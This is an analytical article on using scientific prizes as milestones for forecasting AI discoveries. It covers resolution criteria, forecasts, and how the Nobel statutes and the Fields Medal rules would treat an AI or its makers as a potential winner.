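# Scientific prizes as tests of AI discovery: what the Nobel, Fields, Turing and Breakthrough rules allow

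## Why forecasters use prizes to mark AI discoveries

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) put dates and probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do, and some use scientific prizes as milestones. They usually ask a question such as "When will an AI win a Nobel Prize?" They can then rely on the prize's awarding body, the institution that chooses the winners, to judge how important a piece of science is. The Nobel is the best-known candidate, but the Fields Medal, the Turing Award and the Breakthrough Prize could serve the same purpose in mathematics, computing and several of the sciences.

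| Prize | Who gives it | How often | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prizes in the sciences | Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (physics, chemistry); Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet (physiology or medicine) | Every year | Discoveries, inventions and improvements of the greatest benefit to humankind |
| Fields Medal | International Mathematical Union | Every four years | Outstanding work in mathematics, and the promise of more |
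| Turing Award | Association for Computing Machinery | Every year | Contributions of lasting importance to computing |
| Breakthrough Prize | Breakthrough Prize Foundation | Every year | Advances in the life sciences, fundamental physics and mathematics |

### Criteria and thresholds

A forecast question needs a written condition, called the resolution criterion, for deciding later whether the answer is yes or no. The question "resolves" when someone applies that condition and closes it. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosted the question *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize*, about Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Under its one-sentence criterion, the market would resolve yes if, by the end of 2029, the official Nobel website listed the creators of any version of AlphaFold as winners, in any category, specifically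 for their contributions to it. This set a deadline, a public record to check and a required reason for the award. It was still unclear whether all the creators had to win, and a trader asked about a win by "any of the creators", which matters when a large team has built the system.

Such wording can change a forecast a lot. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave estimates from about 80% to 5% for a contest question about AI-created songs, depending on how the judges would define "AI-created".

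Questions about discovery also need a significance threshold, a statement of how important the finding must be. Without one, the question "When will an AI make a scientific discovery?" already has an answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robotic system that King's group built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Adam's results were new, but nobody would have nominated them for a Nobel, and forecasters who care about AI transforming science are asking about more significant results.

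Hiroaki Kitano, the Japanese systems biologist who proposed the Nobel as a target for AI, explained his choice in *Proposals from Visionary Council*, a set of suggestions by Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues for Japan's Moonshot programme, which funds very ambitious research. He argued that the goal "AI which makes scientific discoveries" would not work because it conveys no clear level of discovery, so he set the level at "Nobel-Prize-worthy". He added "autonomously" to exclude good data-analysis tools, and "by 2050" so that researchers could plan milestones. Someone drafting a resolution criterion today would need the same three elements, though "worthy" does not specify who decides whether a discovery qualifies.

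A threshold can also come from a list of problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute published seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported a 2025 survey of 339 experts, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. Mathematicians had set the difficulty in advance by choosing the problems, and the forecast did not depend on whether anyone paid out the money. The natural sciences have no comparable list, which is one reason forecasters there use the Nobel instead.

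The Nobel appeals to forecasters partly because outsiders do the judging. A company that announces a discovery by its own AI system has a commercial interest in calling it great. The chemists on a Nobel committee have much less at stake, and they assess the finding for their own purposes.

Prizes also set a high standard. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for a discovery that is useful, has rich impact and leads to further understanding, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, which Nature first published in October 2025. Omar Yaghi, who shared the chemistry prize that month, told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that a committee has to know a result is more than a short-lived success, and that proof of its use to society usually comes slowly.

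Prize announcements are also public and dated, so anyone can check a forecast against them. *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (citizen, 2021), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, collected forecasts that centred on August 2027. The Nobel Assembly honoured the work behind the mRNA vaccines on 2 October 2023, almost four years earlier than forecast, and the question resolved the same day.

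### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The Nobel criterion for AI goes back to *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (Kitano, 2016), which proposed a "grand challenge" to build an AI system that can make major discoveries in biomedicine and is worthy of a Nobel Prize. Kitano argued that life scientists publish more than a million papers a year, that no one can read even those in a single specialty, and that the systems under study may be too complex for humans to understand. A machine could instead generate hypotheses in bulk and test them all. In a Japanese article also published in March 2016, Kitano set 2050 as the target date. He had earlier co-founded RoboCup, a robotics competition started in 1993 whose goal is a robot football team that beats the human world champions, also by 2050.

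Five years later, Kitano (2021) named the project in *Nobel Turing Challenge* and reworded its goal. AI scientists were now to "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". Taken literally, this requires an award, whereas the 2016 version required only discoveries of Nobel class.

In the same article, Kitano calls winning the prize a symbolic target that illustrates the level of discovery and stirs up inspiration and controversy. He had written in 2016 that winning was not the ultimate goal. He wanted a machine that makes discoveries continuously and autonomously, chooses its own research topics, and explains to others why its results matter. A Nobel for one AI finding would therefore leave his challenge unfinished, and a machine could in principle complete it without winning any prize.

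Kitano proposed a test that does not require winning an award. The developer of an AI scientist could invent a researcher, register an ORCID (the identity number that scientists attach to their papers) and publish under that name. Kitano pointed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, as proof that people will take a major contribution seriously without ever meeting its author. He considers the challenge "practically achieved" once the Nobel committee is alert to possible confusion about who, or what, a potential recipient is. In a bolder version in the Moonshot proposal, the AI tries to win the prize without anyone finding out that it is a machine. Kitano and colleagues call this the highest level of a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human.

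By October 2025 he had a second substitute. He told Observer it "would be our win" if the Nobel committee created an internal rule to check whether a candidate is human or AI before deciding.

Kitano's two substitute tests, an alert inside the committee or an internal rule about machine candidates, make sense as statements of ambition, since a committee that worries about machine candidates must think them possible. They look weak as criteria for resolving a forecast. The Nobel statutes keep deliberations secret for at least 50 years, so an alert or an internal rule might stay hidden until long after the forecast closed. A committee could also adopt such a rule out of caution, or after a hoax, with no important AI discovery in sight. The forecast would then resolve yes for something that has little to do with significance, and the prize would have lost the features that made it attractive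 to forecasters.

As the idea spread, its requirements loosened. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of autonomous research systems, proposes a "Nobel-Turing Test" that a mixed team of humans and AI agents could also pass. This drops Kitano's requirement of autonomy and makes the test far easier to meet.

### What forecasters have predicted

The public forecast closest to the literal wording is Metaculus's *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?*, which opened on 26 March 2022. Stored copies show three different medians. The copies' dates are unreliable, so the number of forecasters in each is the best guide to their order. Half of the crowd's probability lies between the two quartiles.

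| Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Probability after 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | April 2031 | December 2045 | January 2141 | 18.7% |
| 69 | November 2029 | June 2039 | 2081 | 13.6% |
| 70 | June 2030 | December 2041 | 2088 | not shown |

The last row comes from a link beside citizen's question on COVID-19. It has the highest count, but forecasters can revise their estimates without changing the count, so December 2041 may not be the current median. The crowd is also small. Between the first two rows, the count rose by two and the median fell by six and a half years.

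The spread of the forecasts is more informative than any of the medians. In the copy with 69 forecasters, Metaculus users put a quarter of their probability before the end of 2029 and another quarter after 2081. Some of that spread is ordinary disagreement about the pace of AI, but some may come from forecasters having different events in mind. This can't be checked from the stored copies, which include the title and the numbers but not the resolution criterion. A forecaster who thinks no committee will ever name a machine as a winner should answer "after 2199", however fast AI improves.

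Individual researchers have been bolder. Ross King, who built Adam and helps to organise the Nobel Turing Challenge, told the journalist who wrote the October 2025 article that AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes. The question was "if it will take 50 years or 10". By August 2026 he said progress towards the 2050 goal was ahead of schedule. Sam Rodriques, chief executive of the research laboratory FutureHouse, expected a discovery worthy of a Nobel "by 2030 at the latest", as Scientific American reported, most likely in materials science or in the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's or Alzheimer's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 that an AI working with humans would reach a Nobel-level discovery within twelve months, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. All three men work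 on the systems whose success they predict.

Yaghi, whose laboratory uses AI heavily, is more doubtful than they are. He told Grove that AI would not, in his lifetime, matter more than the humans involved in prize-winning research. His forecast and Clark's could both come true, because Clark's requires only one great finding from a joint effort, while Yaghi's is about whose contribution counts for more.

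### Four readings of "an AI wins a Nobel"

A commenter on another Manifold market, *Will a Nobel prize be awarded for the invention of AGI*, noticed that one phrase could describe several events. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The AGI might win the prize, its creators might win for discoveries it made in physics or chemistry, or a committee might honour the invention of AGI itself. King and Rodriques had a fourth meaning in mind, in which the science is good enough for a prize, whether or not it wins one.

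An invented case shows how widely the answers can differ. Two engineers build a system called Heron. In 2029 Heron picks its own research question, runs experiments on laboratory robots and identifies an enzyme that clears damaged protein from the brain in Parkinson's disease. A neurologist, Ana Ruiz, sees the enzyme's potential, confirms its effect in patients and spends years persuading her field. In 2032 a forecasting site asks experts to compare the finding with past prize-winning work, and they judge it equally good. In 2036 the engineers share the chemistry prize for designing Heron. In 2041 Ruiz wins the medicine prize for the enzyme, and Heron itself is never named as a winner.

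The year in which an AI won a Nobel depends on what "an AI wins" means. The quality reading requires judges to find the AI's discovery as good as prize-winning work, whether or not anybody gives a prize, and gives 2032. The builder reading requires an awarding body to honour people for making an AI system or method, and gives 2036. The discovery reading requires an award to people or an organisation for a finding that an AI made, and gives 2041. The named-laureate reading requires the awarding body to announce the AI system itself as a winner, which has not happened.

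These dates could easily come in a different order. The builder reading, in which an AI wins when its makers do, doesn't require the AI to make a discovery that deserves a prize. It has already come true, since two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the Metaculus question *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* resolved yes. Anyone still waiting for "an AI" to win must therefore mean something else.

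The discovery reading comes closest to what many people seem to want, but it raises the hardest question of fact, which is whether Heron or Ruiz discovered the enzyme's role. Stefan Hell, who won the chemistry prize in 2014, would lean towards Ruiz. He argued to Grove that a Nobel-worthy discovery includes recognising that a result is worthwhile and showing how it will change science. He compared an unaided AI to the Vikings, who reached America centuries before Columbus but changed nothing. On his view, the AI's share of the discovery shrinks whenever a human has to notice what it has found. The committee's citation, the short official statement of what a prize is for, might not mention Heron, and a forecaster would then have to work out who did what from papers and laboratory records.

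The quality reading avoids the long wait for a committee, but someone else must then judge the discovery, and the main weakness is that this judge may not be independent. King's, Rodriques's and Clark's predictions use this reading, as does Kitano's original wording from 2016. Rodriques's 2030 and a Metaculus median around 2040 may therefore refer to different events, and the ten-year gap need not reflect any disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

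## Whether the Nobel rules let an AI be named a laureate

The named-laureate reading requires an awarding body to name an AI system as a Nobel winner. Two sets of rules determine whether one could do so. The statutes of the Nobel Foundation, which manages Alfred Nobel's fortune, apply to every Nobel Prize. Each awarding body also has its own regulations on matters such as who may nominate.

Neither the Nobel Foundation's statutes, as shown on its website in January 2025, nor the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' regulations for the science prizes mention machines. The table shows which of the existing rules, written with human winners in mind, would stop an AI proposed for a science prize from winning.

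| Clause | Rule | Effect on an AI |
|---|---|---|
| §1 | The will gives each science prize to "the person who" made the discovery | Bars it, if "person" has its ordinary meaning |
| §4 | No award for work by a person who has since died | Does not touch it |
| §4 | No more than three persons may divide a prize amount | Fits it badly |
| §4 | An awarding body may decide to honour an institution or association | Does not touch it, but could let its maker win |
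| §5 | The work must be of outstanding importance | Does not touch it |
| §7 | A qualified person must nominate in writing, and nobody may apply on their own behalf | Does not touch it |
| §9 | Winners receive a cheque, a diploma and a medal, and should give a lecture | Fits it badly |
| §10 | Nobody can appeal, and the papers stay secret for at least 50 years | Does not touch it |

### "The person who"

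Nobel's will, which §1 reproduces, gives the physics prize to "the person who" made the most important discovery or invention in the field. The clauses on chemistry and medicine use the same phrase. Nobel also asked the awarding bodies to ignore nationality and choose the most worthy candidate, "whether he be a Scandinavian or not". He plainly expected human winners, but neither the will nor the statutes define "person".

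Nobel's original Swedish phrase is *den som*, "the one who", so the word "person" comes from the translation. This doesn't help an AI much, because the statutes' rules on sharing a prize also refer to "persons".

A better argument for the AI is that the awarding bodies have never followed the will exactly, so perhaps they could also read its phrase "the person" to include a machine. Nobel wanted to reward work from "the preceding year", but §2 also allows older work whose importance has only recently become clear. He wrote "the person" in the singular, yet Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman shared the physics prize as early as 1902, as Scientific American recounts. His clause on peace also begins with "the person who", but the Norwegian Nobel Committee had honoured organisations 30 times by the end of 2023.

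But each of those departures rests on a sentence in the rules. §2 explains "the preceding year", and §4 provides for joint winners and for institutions. No such sentence provides for naming an AI. The drafters of the first statutes, in 1900, can't have meant to exclude something they had never imagined, but a committee needs some authority for an award, and their silence doesn't provide any. Sweden's central bank kept the same formula when it founded the economics prize in 1968. The *Statutes for the prize in economic sciences* quote the words "a person who has written a work" from the bank's deed of gift.

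Even if a parliament gave AI systems legal personhood, the statutes would give little support to the argument that an AI was a "person" under the will. The word most naturally means a human being. Many legal systems also treat companies as persons, which can own property and sue, but if "person" already included everything that the law treats as a person, §4 would not need a separate sentence about institutions.

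### Why the rule on dead candidates does not apply

People often sum up the Nobel rules by saying that only the living can win. Associated Press (2011), for example, described the medicine committee as "only supposed to consider living scientists". By that summary, an AI would be ineligible because it isn't alive.

The clause in §4 excludes only work "produced by a person since deceased". It does not rule out an AI, because an AI either is not a person or, if it counts as one, has not died. An AI that counts as a person would also meet the will's requirement of a "person who" made the discovery.

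The same holds for a system that its developer has switched off. The developer can usually keep a copy of the trained model and start it again, so "deceased" describes it poorly. Anyone who argued that the AI had died would also have to accept that it had been a person, and would therefore give up the stronger objection that an AI is not a person.

If the awarding bodies lifted the ban on posthumous awards, Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped to reveal the structure of DNA, might become eligible. The change would not affect an AI's eligibility, because the obstacle there is the word "person" in the rules.

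### A prize for an AI company

The last paragraph of §4 lets each awarding body decide whether its prize may go to an institution or association. This power is about as old as the prizes, and an early handbook, *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, already lists it among the rules.

The awarding bodies have used the institution clause very differently. The Norwegian committee's *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* open the prize to institutions and associations. The Academy's equivalent for physics and chemistry, the *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*, has no such provision. By the end of 2023 the two Swedish science bodies had awarded 346 prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine, all to individuals. In October 2026 the Indian science writer Dharmapalan (2026) was still urging them to use the clause more imaginatively, in *Why is the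 nobel still Individual?*

An AI company could therefore win a science prize without any change to the Foundation's statutes. The Academy would have to decide that its prizes are open to institutions, but §4 does not require it to write that decision into its regulations first. It would also have to decide that a commercial firm counts as an "institution or association", terms the statutes do not define. A university institute or a non-profit laboratory would more clearly fit that description.

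Such an award would not satisfy the named-laureate reading, because the winner would be the firm that owns the AI. Depending on the citation, it might satisfy the builder reading or the discovery reading.

Someone might try to get an AI named a laureate by setting up a foundation solely to run one AI system and naming the foundation after it. If the Academy then honoured the "Heron Foundation", newspapers could easily report that Heron had won. The laureate would still be the foundation, so a resolution criterion that requires the AI itself to be the named laureate should say that an organisation named after an AI does not count.

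### The three-person limit and IceCube

Under §4, an awarding body may split a prize amount equally between two works. Two or three people who produced a work together receive the prize jointly, but no more than three people can share the amount. An AI that had worked alone would need only one of the three places, so the limit would not exclude it.

The three-person limit is hard to apply when people have worked alongside the AI. Suppose that Heron, the invented system from the last section, made a discovery together with three engineers. If Heron is a person, there are four candidates and one must be left out. If it isn't, it doesn't count toward the limit, but the will doesn't cover it either. Developers can also run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, and nothing in the statutes determines whether those copies would count as one winner or thousands.

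In practice the limit matters more to the people around an AI than to the AI. The Academy showed how far its preference for individuals can go when it gave the whole 2026 physics prize to Francis Halzen, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to Financial Express' *Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), the citation honours his "decisive contributions to the IceCube Neutrino Observatory" and the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space. IceCube uses thousands of light sensors buried in about a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice to detect neutrinos, which are almost massless and rarely interact with matter. In 2013 its researchers reported the first clear detection of high-energy neutrinos from beyond the Milky Way.

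About 450 physicists from 58 institutions in 14 countries take part in IceCube, according to Outlook India's *Francis Halzen Wins Nobel Physics Prize* (2026). The three-person limit cannot explain why only one of them, Francis Halzen, won, because it left two places free. The Academy could also have considered the whole collaboration under the institution clause. It instead honoured Halzen, who had worked towards such a detector since the 1980s. Mark Pearce, who chairs the physics committee, said that Halzen's tenacity and vision had prepared the way for a new kind of astronomy.

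Dharmapalan accepts that Halzen deserved recognition but objects to crediting one person for a huge joint effort. By his count, the physics prize went to one person 47 times, two people 33 times and three people 39 times before 2026. He suggests that the Academy could name a collaboration as the laureate, represented by a few of its leaders, or raise the limit in exceptional cases. His critics would object that more winners would mean less prestige, and he replies that prestige comes from the achievement. Neither reform would make an AI eligible, because a collaboration consists of people and a higher limit would still apply to the number of people.

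The wording of the citation matters more for AI. The citation names IceCube, but the observatory, which Pearce called "a fantastic instrument", is not a laureate. The Academy could likewise mention an AI system in the citation for a discovery it made and give the medal to whoever had led the work on it. A criterion based on the citation mentioning an AI would then resolve yes, but one based on the AI being a laureate would resolve no.

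### From nomination to ceremony

The remaining clauses would be much smaller obstacles for an AI. Section 5 requires that experience or expert scrutiny has shown that the work has the outstanding importance the will intends. This test applies to the work, so an AI's discovery could pass it on the same evidence as anyone else's. If no candidate's work passes, the awarding body holds the prize money over until the following year.

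§7 requires a written nomination from a qualified person and rules out personal applications. An AI that wrote to Stockholm on its own behalf would get no further than a human who did the same. For physics and chemistry, the Academy's regulations give the right to nominate to six groups:

- members of the Academy, Swedish and foreign;
- members of the Nobel committees for physics and chemistry;
- scientists who have won a prize from the Academy;
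- professors of physics and chemistry at universities and institutes of technology in the five Nordic countries, and at Karolinska Institutet;
- holders of similar chairs at six or more other universities, which the Academy selects;
- other scientists whom the Academy invites.

Many of these people already work with AI, and some build it. The two makers of AlphaFold who shared the 2024 chemistry prize joined the third group by winning. They could nominate an AI system from their own company, and the rule against personal applications would not clearly stop them, because the system and its maker are different candidates. Nominating the company itself would look much more like a personal application.

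Finding a nominator would therefore be easier than getting through the rest of the selection process. The committees invite nominations each September, and the deadline for the next year's prize is at the start of February. For physics and chemistry, a committee of five then assesses the candidates and makes a proposal, the Academy's specialists in the field comment on it, and the Academy makes the final decision. For medicine, the Nobel Assembly votes by secret ballot. The *Statutes of the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet* require only a simple majority, and members draw lots if the vote is tied. An AI's supporters would have to persuade most of a large group of scientists that the candidate was eligible at all.

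Nothing in §9 would prevent a ceremony for an AI laureate, though it would be odd. An AI cannot physically take the medal and ordinarily has no bank account for the cheque. If a winner has not cashed the cheque by 1 October of the following year, the money goes back into the Foundation's funds, but §9 has no provision for cancelling the prize itself. A winner should also give a lecture on the work "whenever this is possible", and an AI could probably produce a good one.

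§10 neither helps nor hinders an AI, but it keeps nominations as well as deliberations secret for 50 years, which limits what forecasters can find out. The Academy normally keeps material about a living researcher's work closed for even longer. If a professor nominated an AI for the 2027 physics prize, outsiders could not confirm it from the archive before 2077.

### How the Foundation dealt with Ralph Steinman's death

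In 2011 the Foundation had to apply its statutes to a case that nobody had planned for. On Monday 3 October the Nobel Assembly announced that Ralph Steinman, a cell biologist, would share the medicine prize with Bruce Beutler and Jules Hoffmann. The Assembly did not know that Steinman had died of pancreatic cancer on 30 September.

Taken literally, §4 ruled Steinman out. Its one exception is for a prizewinner who dies before receiving the prize, and Steinman had died before he was named a prizewinner. The Foundation held an emergency meeting and announced the same day that the award would stand. According to Associated Press, the Foundation reasoned that the Assembly had acted in good faith, believing Steinman was alive. His case therefore seemed closer to that of a laureate who dies between the announcement and the ceremony.

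The Foundation, then, looked for the nearest rule and gave weight to what the judges had believed. That approach would do little for an openly nominated AI, because the judges would know what they were voting for and could not claim to have been mistaken. The nearest existing rule would be the one on institutions, which would apply to the company that runs the AI rather than to the AI itself.

Kitano's disguised AI scientist would be harder to deal with. Suppose the Academy gives the chemistry prize to a researcher nobody has met, and a journalist then discovers that an AI did all the work under an invented name. The Academy would have acted in good faith, as the Assembly did in 2011. But unlike Steinman, who had been eligible until three days before the announcement, the invented researcher would never have been eligible. The Foundation might withdraw the award or try to transfer it to the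 people behind the system, although the statutes provide for neither. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the award would stand.

§10 bars outsiders from appealing a prize decision, but in 2011 the Foundation checked one against the statutes on its own initiative. It would probably do the same if the Academy announced an AI as a laureate without first changing the rules.

### What Nobel officials and laureates said in Seoul

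Officials and laureates discussed AI and the future of science at the Nobel Prize Dialogue, a public event in Seoul on 20 September 2026. Hanna Stjärne, then the Nobel Foundation's executive director, said the prize would continue to reward achievements that benefit humankind. According to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), she said that AI was affecting the prize as it became more important in research, but that the criteria for winning would not change.

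Stjärne's principle concerns the achievement, and an AI's discovery could meet it. A drug found by an AI would benefit patients as much as one found by a chemist. She left open who should receive the prize in that case. She sat on the board that votes on changes to the statutes, so her remarks suggest that the Foundation had no plans to rewrite them. She announced her resignation on 16 October for personal and health reasons, according to Anews' *Executive director of Nobel Foundation steps down* (2026), and her successor may see the matter differently.

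Eva Olsson, a physicist at Chalmers University of Technology who helps to select the physics winners, was more specific. She said that the judges concentrate on who was first to make an invention or innovation, and that AI would not change how they identify winners. Among the speakers, her view probably counts for most, because a candidate for the physics prize has to get past her committee. But if an AI chose the question, ran the experiments and recognised the result before any human did, the AI might be first by her test. The judges would then have to look for the person who came closest to being first.

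Two laureates disagreed about whether an AI could win a Nobel. Brian Schmidt, who shared the physics prize in 2011, said that an AI able to ask and pursue its own questions would open a completely different era for science. He still said no to an AI winning the Nobel, according to 유 (2026), in *노벨상 석학들이 본 AI시대 “인류사 난제 해결할 강력한 도구”*. Craig Mello, who shared the medicine prize in 2006, thought that a breakthrough that freed people from suffering would be a victory for both humanity and AI. He asked whether an AI couldn't win a Nobel too, since the prize honours discoveries.

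Mello and Schmidt can each point to part of Nobel's will. Mello starts from the "discovery", which an AI could make, and Schmidt's answer fits "the person who" made it. Schmidt also said that responsibility lies with the humans who use AI. That may be a good reason to give them the prize, but the statutes don't require a winner to be able to answer for the work. On the text alone, Schmidt has the better case, because the will requires both a discovery and a person. Mello's question makes more sense as a reason to change the rules.

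### How the rules can change

The Foundation can amend its statutes, and §23 sets out the procedure:

1. An awarding body, the Foundation's board or the trustees propose a change. The trustees are fifteen delegates whom the awarding bodies elect.
2. If the proposal came from an awarding body or the board, the trustees give their opinion on it.
3. The four awarding bodies vote. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences has two votes, and the Nobel Assembly, the Swedish Academy (literature) and the Norwegian Nobel Committee (peace) have one each. The proposal needs at least three of the five.
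4. If the change affects the interests of only one awarding body, that body must also approve it.
5. The board takes the final vote, in line with the Swedish Foundations Act.

A body that gives no opinion within four months of receiving notice cannot hold up the decision.

To add a sentence to §4 letting every awarding body honour an AI system, the Academy of Sciences would need the support of one other body. The other three bodies could pass it against the Academy's wishes, but this would achieve little for physics and chemistry, since the Academy would still choose the winners and could always decline to choose an AI. If the new sentence covered only the Academy's own prizes, the Academy could veto it but would still need one other body's support to pass it.

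A settlement reached on 5 June 1898 limits some changes to the prize rules. Several of Nobel's relatives who had claims on his estate agreed with its representatives to accept the will and give up any right to protest against later explanations of it or additions to it. In return they secured a few lasting principles. The awarding bodies must give each prize at least once every five years, a prize must be worth at least 60% of the yearly income available for it, and no prize may be divided into more than three prizes.

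This last principle, which comes from the settlement, restricts the number of prizes and is separate from the three-person limit in §4. The early statutes had only the first restriction. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* describes a rule under which "two or more persons" who had produced a work received the prize jointly, with no upper limit. A later handbook, *Sweden*, which covers changes up to 1910, gives much the same account. Scientific American attributes today's wording, including the three-person limit, to the Foundation and the heirs in 1898, but the two handbooks indicate that the limit came later. The awarding bodies could presumably remove it through §23, although a lawyer might argue that ten shares of one prize amount to ten prizes.

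The settlement adds nothing to what the will says about what kind of being may win. The heirs gave up their right to protest against additions, so their descendants would have little basis for opposing the addition of a sentence about AI.

The rule on posthumous awards has changed too. Erik Axel Karlfeldt won the literature prize after his death in 1931, and Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, won the Peace Prize after his death in 1961. They were the only posthumous winners before the Foundation barred such awards in 1974, according to The Local's *Posthumous awards*.

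Awarding bodies have thus changed the rules on who can win at least twice. Both changes narrowed eligibility, one by capping the number of people who can share a prize and the other by excluding the dead. Admitting AI systems would widen eligibility, against the apparent meaning of the will, which the board can't rewrite. The board can add an explanation, as §2 does for "the preceding year", but extending "the person" to software is a much bigger step than extending "the preceding year" to a decade. According to the Academy's regulations, the Foundations Act requires a state authority's permission for some amendments to those regulations. Swedish lawyers would have to determine whether an amendment on AI needs it.

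### Forbidden, excluded or possible

No Nobel rule explicitly bars an AI from being named a laureate. The closest is the phrase "the person who", which excludes an AI only because "person" ordinarily doesn't include machines. The other rules either don't apply to an AI or would cause problems that a willing committee could solve.

In practice an AI is still excluded. The Academy has no text that would justify naming one, and it has honoured only individuals even where the statutes allow it to honour an institution. In 2026 it honoured a single physicist for the work of a collaboration of hundreds, although it could have named two more people. Olsson expects no change in how the judges identify winners. When an AI makes a great discovery, the Academy will almost certainly look for the people behind it.

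An amendment could make an AI eligible. Adding one sentence to §4, next to the one on institutions, would probably be enough, if it won three of the five votes, the board approved it and Swedish law allowed it. Forecasters who use the named-laureate reading should watch §4, because the Foundation publishes its statutes and a change would probably come before any award to an AI.

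## The rules of the Fields Medal, the Turing Award and the Breakthrough Prize

The rules of the Fields Medal, the Turing Award and the Breakthrough Prize are shorter than the Nobel statutes and leave most hard cases to a committee. The differences among the three still matter to anyone writing a resolution criterion, because one prize could be awarded for an AI's discovery within three months, while another might take four years or have no eligible recipient.

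### Who can win a Fields Medal

People already use the Fields Medal as a milestone for AI. A machine winning one "still feels reassuringly distant", according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), whose members are national mathematical organisations, awards the Fields Medals at its congress every four years. A committee, normally chaired by the IMU's president, picks the winners. According to the IMU's *Fields Medal* page, the committee must choose at least two medallists, with "a strong preference for four", and should try to represent a diversity of mathematical fields. Candidates may turn 40 during the congress year but not before it. The next congress opens in Glasgow on 11 July 2030, so only people born in 1990 or later will be eligible.

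The page contains no requirement that a medallist be human or alive. By contrast, the IMU's *Statutes for the Chern Medal Award* open that medal to "all living, natural persons, regardless of age or vocation". "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as distinct from a company, so the phrase excludes both an AI and the firm that owns it.

The Fields Medal rules lack the Chern statutes' wording, but this is weak evidence that the IMU meant to allow an AI winner, because the Fields Medal is about seventy years older and nobody in the 1930s needed to specify that a mathematician was human. The IMU evidently assumes that its winners are persons, since the Chern statutes also say that "no person" may receive more than one IMU award, a rule that covers the Fields Medal and makes an exception for one prize.

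All current AI systems are well under the age limit of 40, but an AI would have more trouble meeting the medal's other condition. The medal recognises both existing work and "the promise of future achievement", and MacTutor's *The Fields Medal* traces the age limit to the wish of the medal's founder, the Canadian mathematician John Charles Fields, to reward both. A committee assessing a single model might see almost no promise, because developers often retire a model within a year or two, though it might see more than in any human candidate if it also counted the model's successors.

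The promise clause also matters for a mathematician who worked with an AI. A theorem is good evidence of what someone will do next if they proved it alone, but weaker evidence if an AI supplied the key idea. The committee might then ask whether the candidate chose a fruitful problem, picked out the right idea among many wrong ones, or explained why the proof works. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 medallists, says in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very shortly at what professional mathematicians now do. If he is right, the next committee will have to judge the promise of mathematicians when AI can already do their present work better than they can.

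The 1924 congress provided for two medals, and in 1966 mathematicians agreed on up to four. Each medal goes to one mathematician, whereas up to three people can share a Nobel Prize. Hong Wang won in 2026 for work that included the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a century-old problem about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. She solved it with Josh Zahl, according to The Standard's *Fields medal awarded to four young mathematicians* (2026), but he was not among the four medallists. If the committee can honour one of two human co-authors, it can also honour a mathematician who worked with an AI system.

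The four-year cycle may matter more to forecasters than any other rule. The IMU presented the 2026 medals on 23 July 2026. A question about a future Fields Medal will almost certainly resolve no if it closes before July 2030, whatever AI achieves by then. A question that closes at the end of 2030 has one chance to resolve yes.

### Andrew Wiles and the age limit

In June 1993 the British mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had gone unproved for more than 350 years. He had turned 40 that April. Under the present wording of the age rule, a medallist at the August 1994 congress in Zurich had to turn 40 in 1994 or later, so Wiles was too old by less than nine months.

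His proof wasn't ready either, because it had a gap that he and his former student Richard Taylor didn't close until September 1994, a few weeks after the congress ended. By the next congress, in 1998, Wiles was 45, and the IMU gave him a silver plaque instead of a medal.

Even one of the most famous results of a century can therefore go without a medal. Forecasters learn from a medal that leading mathematicians consider a result important, but they learn much less from the lack of one, because the result's author may have been too old or the proof may have come a month late. If an AI proved a great theorem and everyone who worked with it was over 40, the committee would have no eligible human to honour.

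The age limit can also affect how people work. Quanta Magazine's *Jacob Tsimerman Wins 2026 Fields Medal for André-Oort Conjecture Proof* (2026) reports that Tsimerman, who was 38 and knew that 2026 was his last chance, decided to dedicate himself to winning. A mathematician in that position in 2029 would have a strong reason to use any AI system that could finish a proof in time.

The IMU recently created the Ladyzhenskaya Medal, which could go to some of the people the Fields Medal misses. From 2030, the IMU will award it at each congress to up to two mid-career mathematicians in any branch of the subject. Forecasters who want to know whether mathematicians have honoured AI-assisted work could reasonably count this medal too.

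### The IMU's position on AI and the 2030 medals

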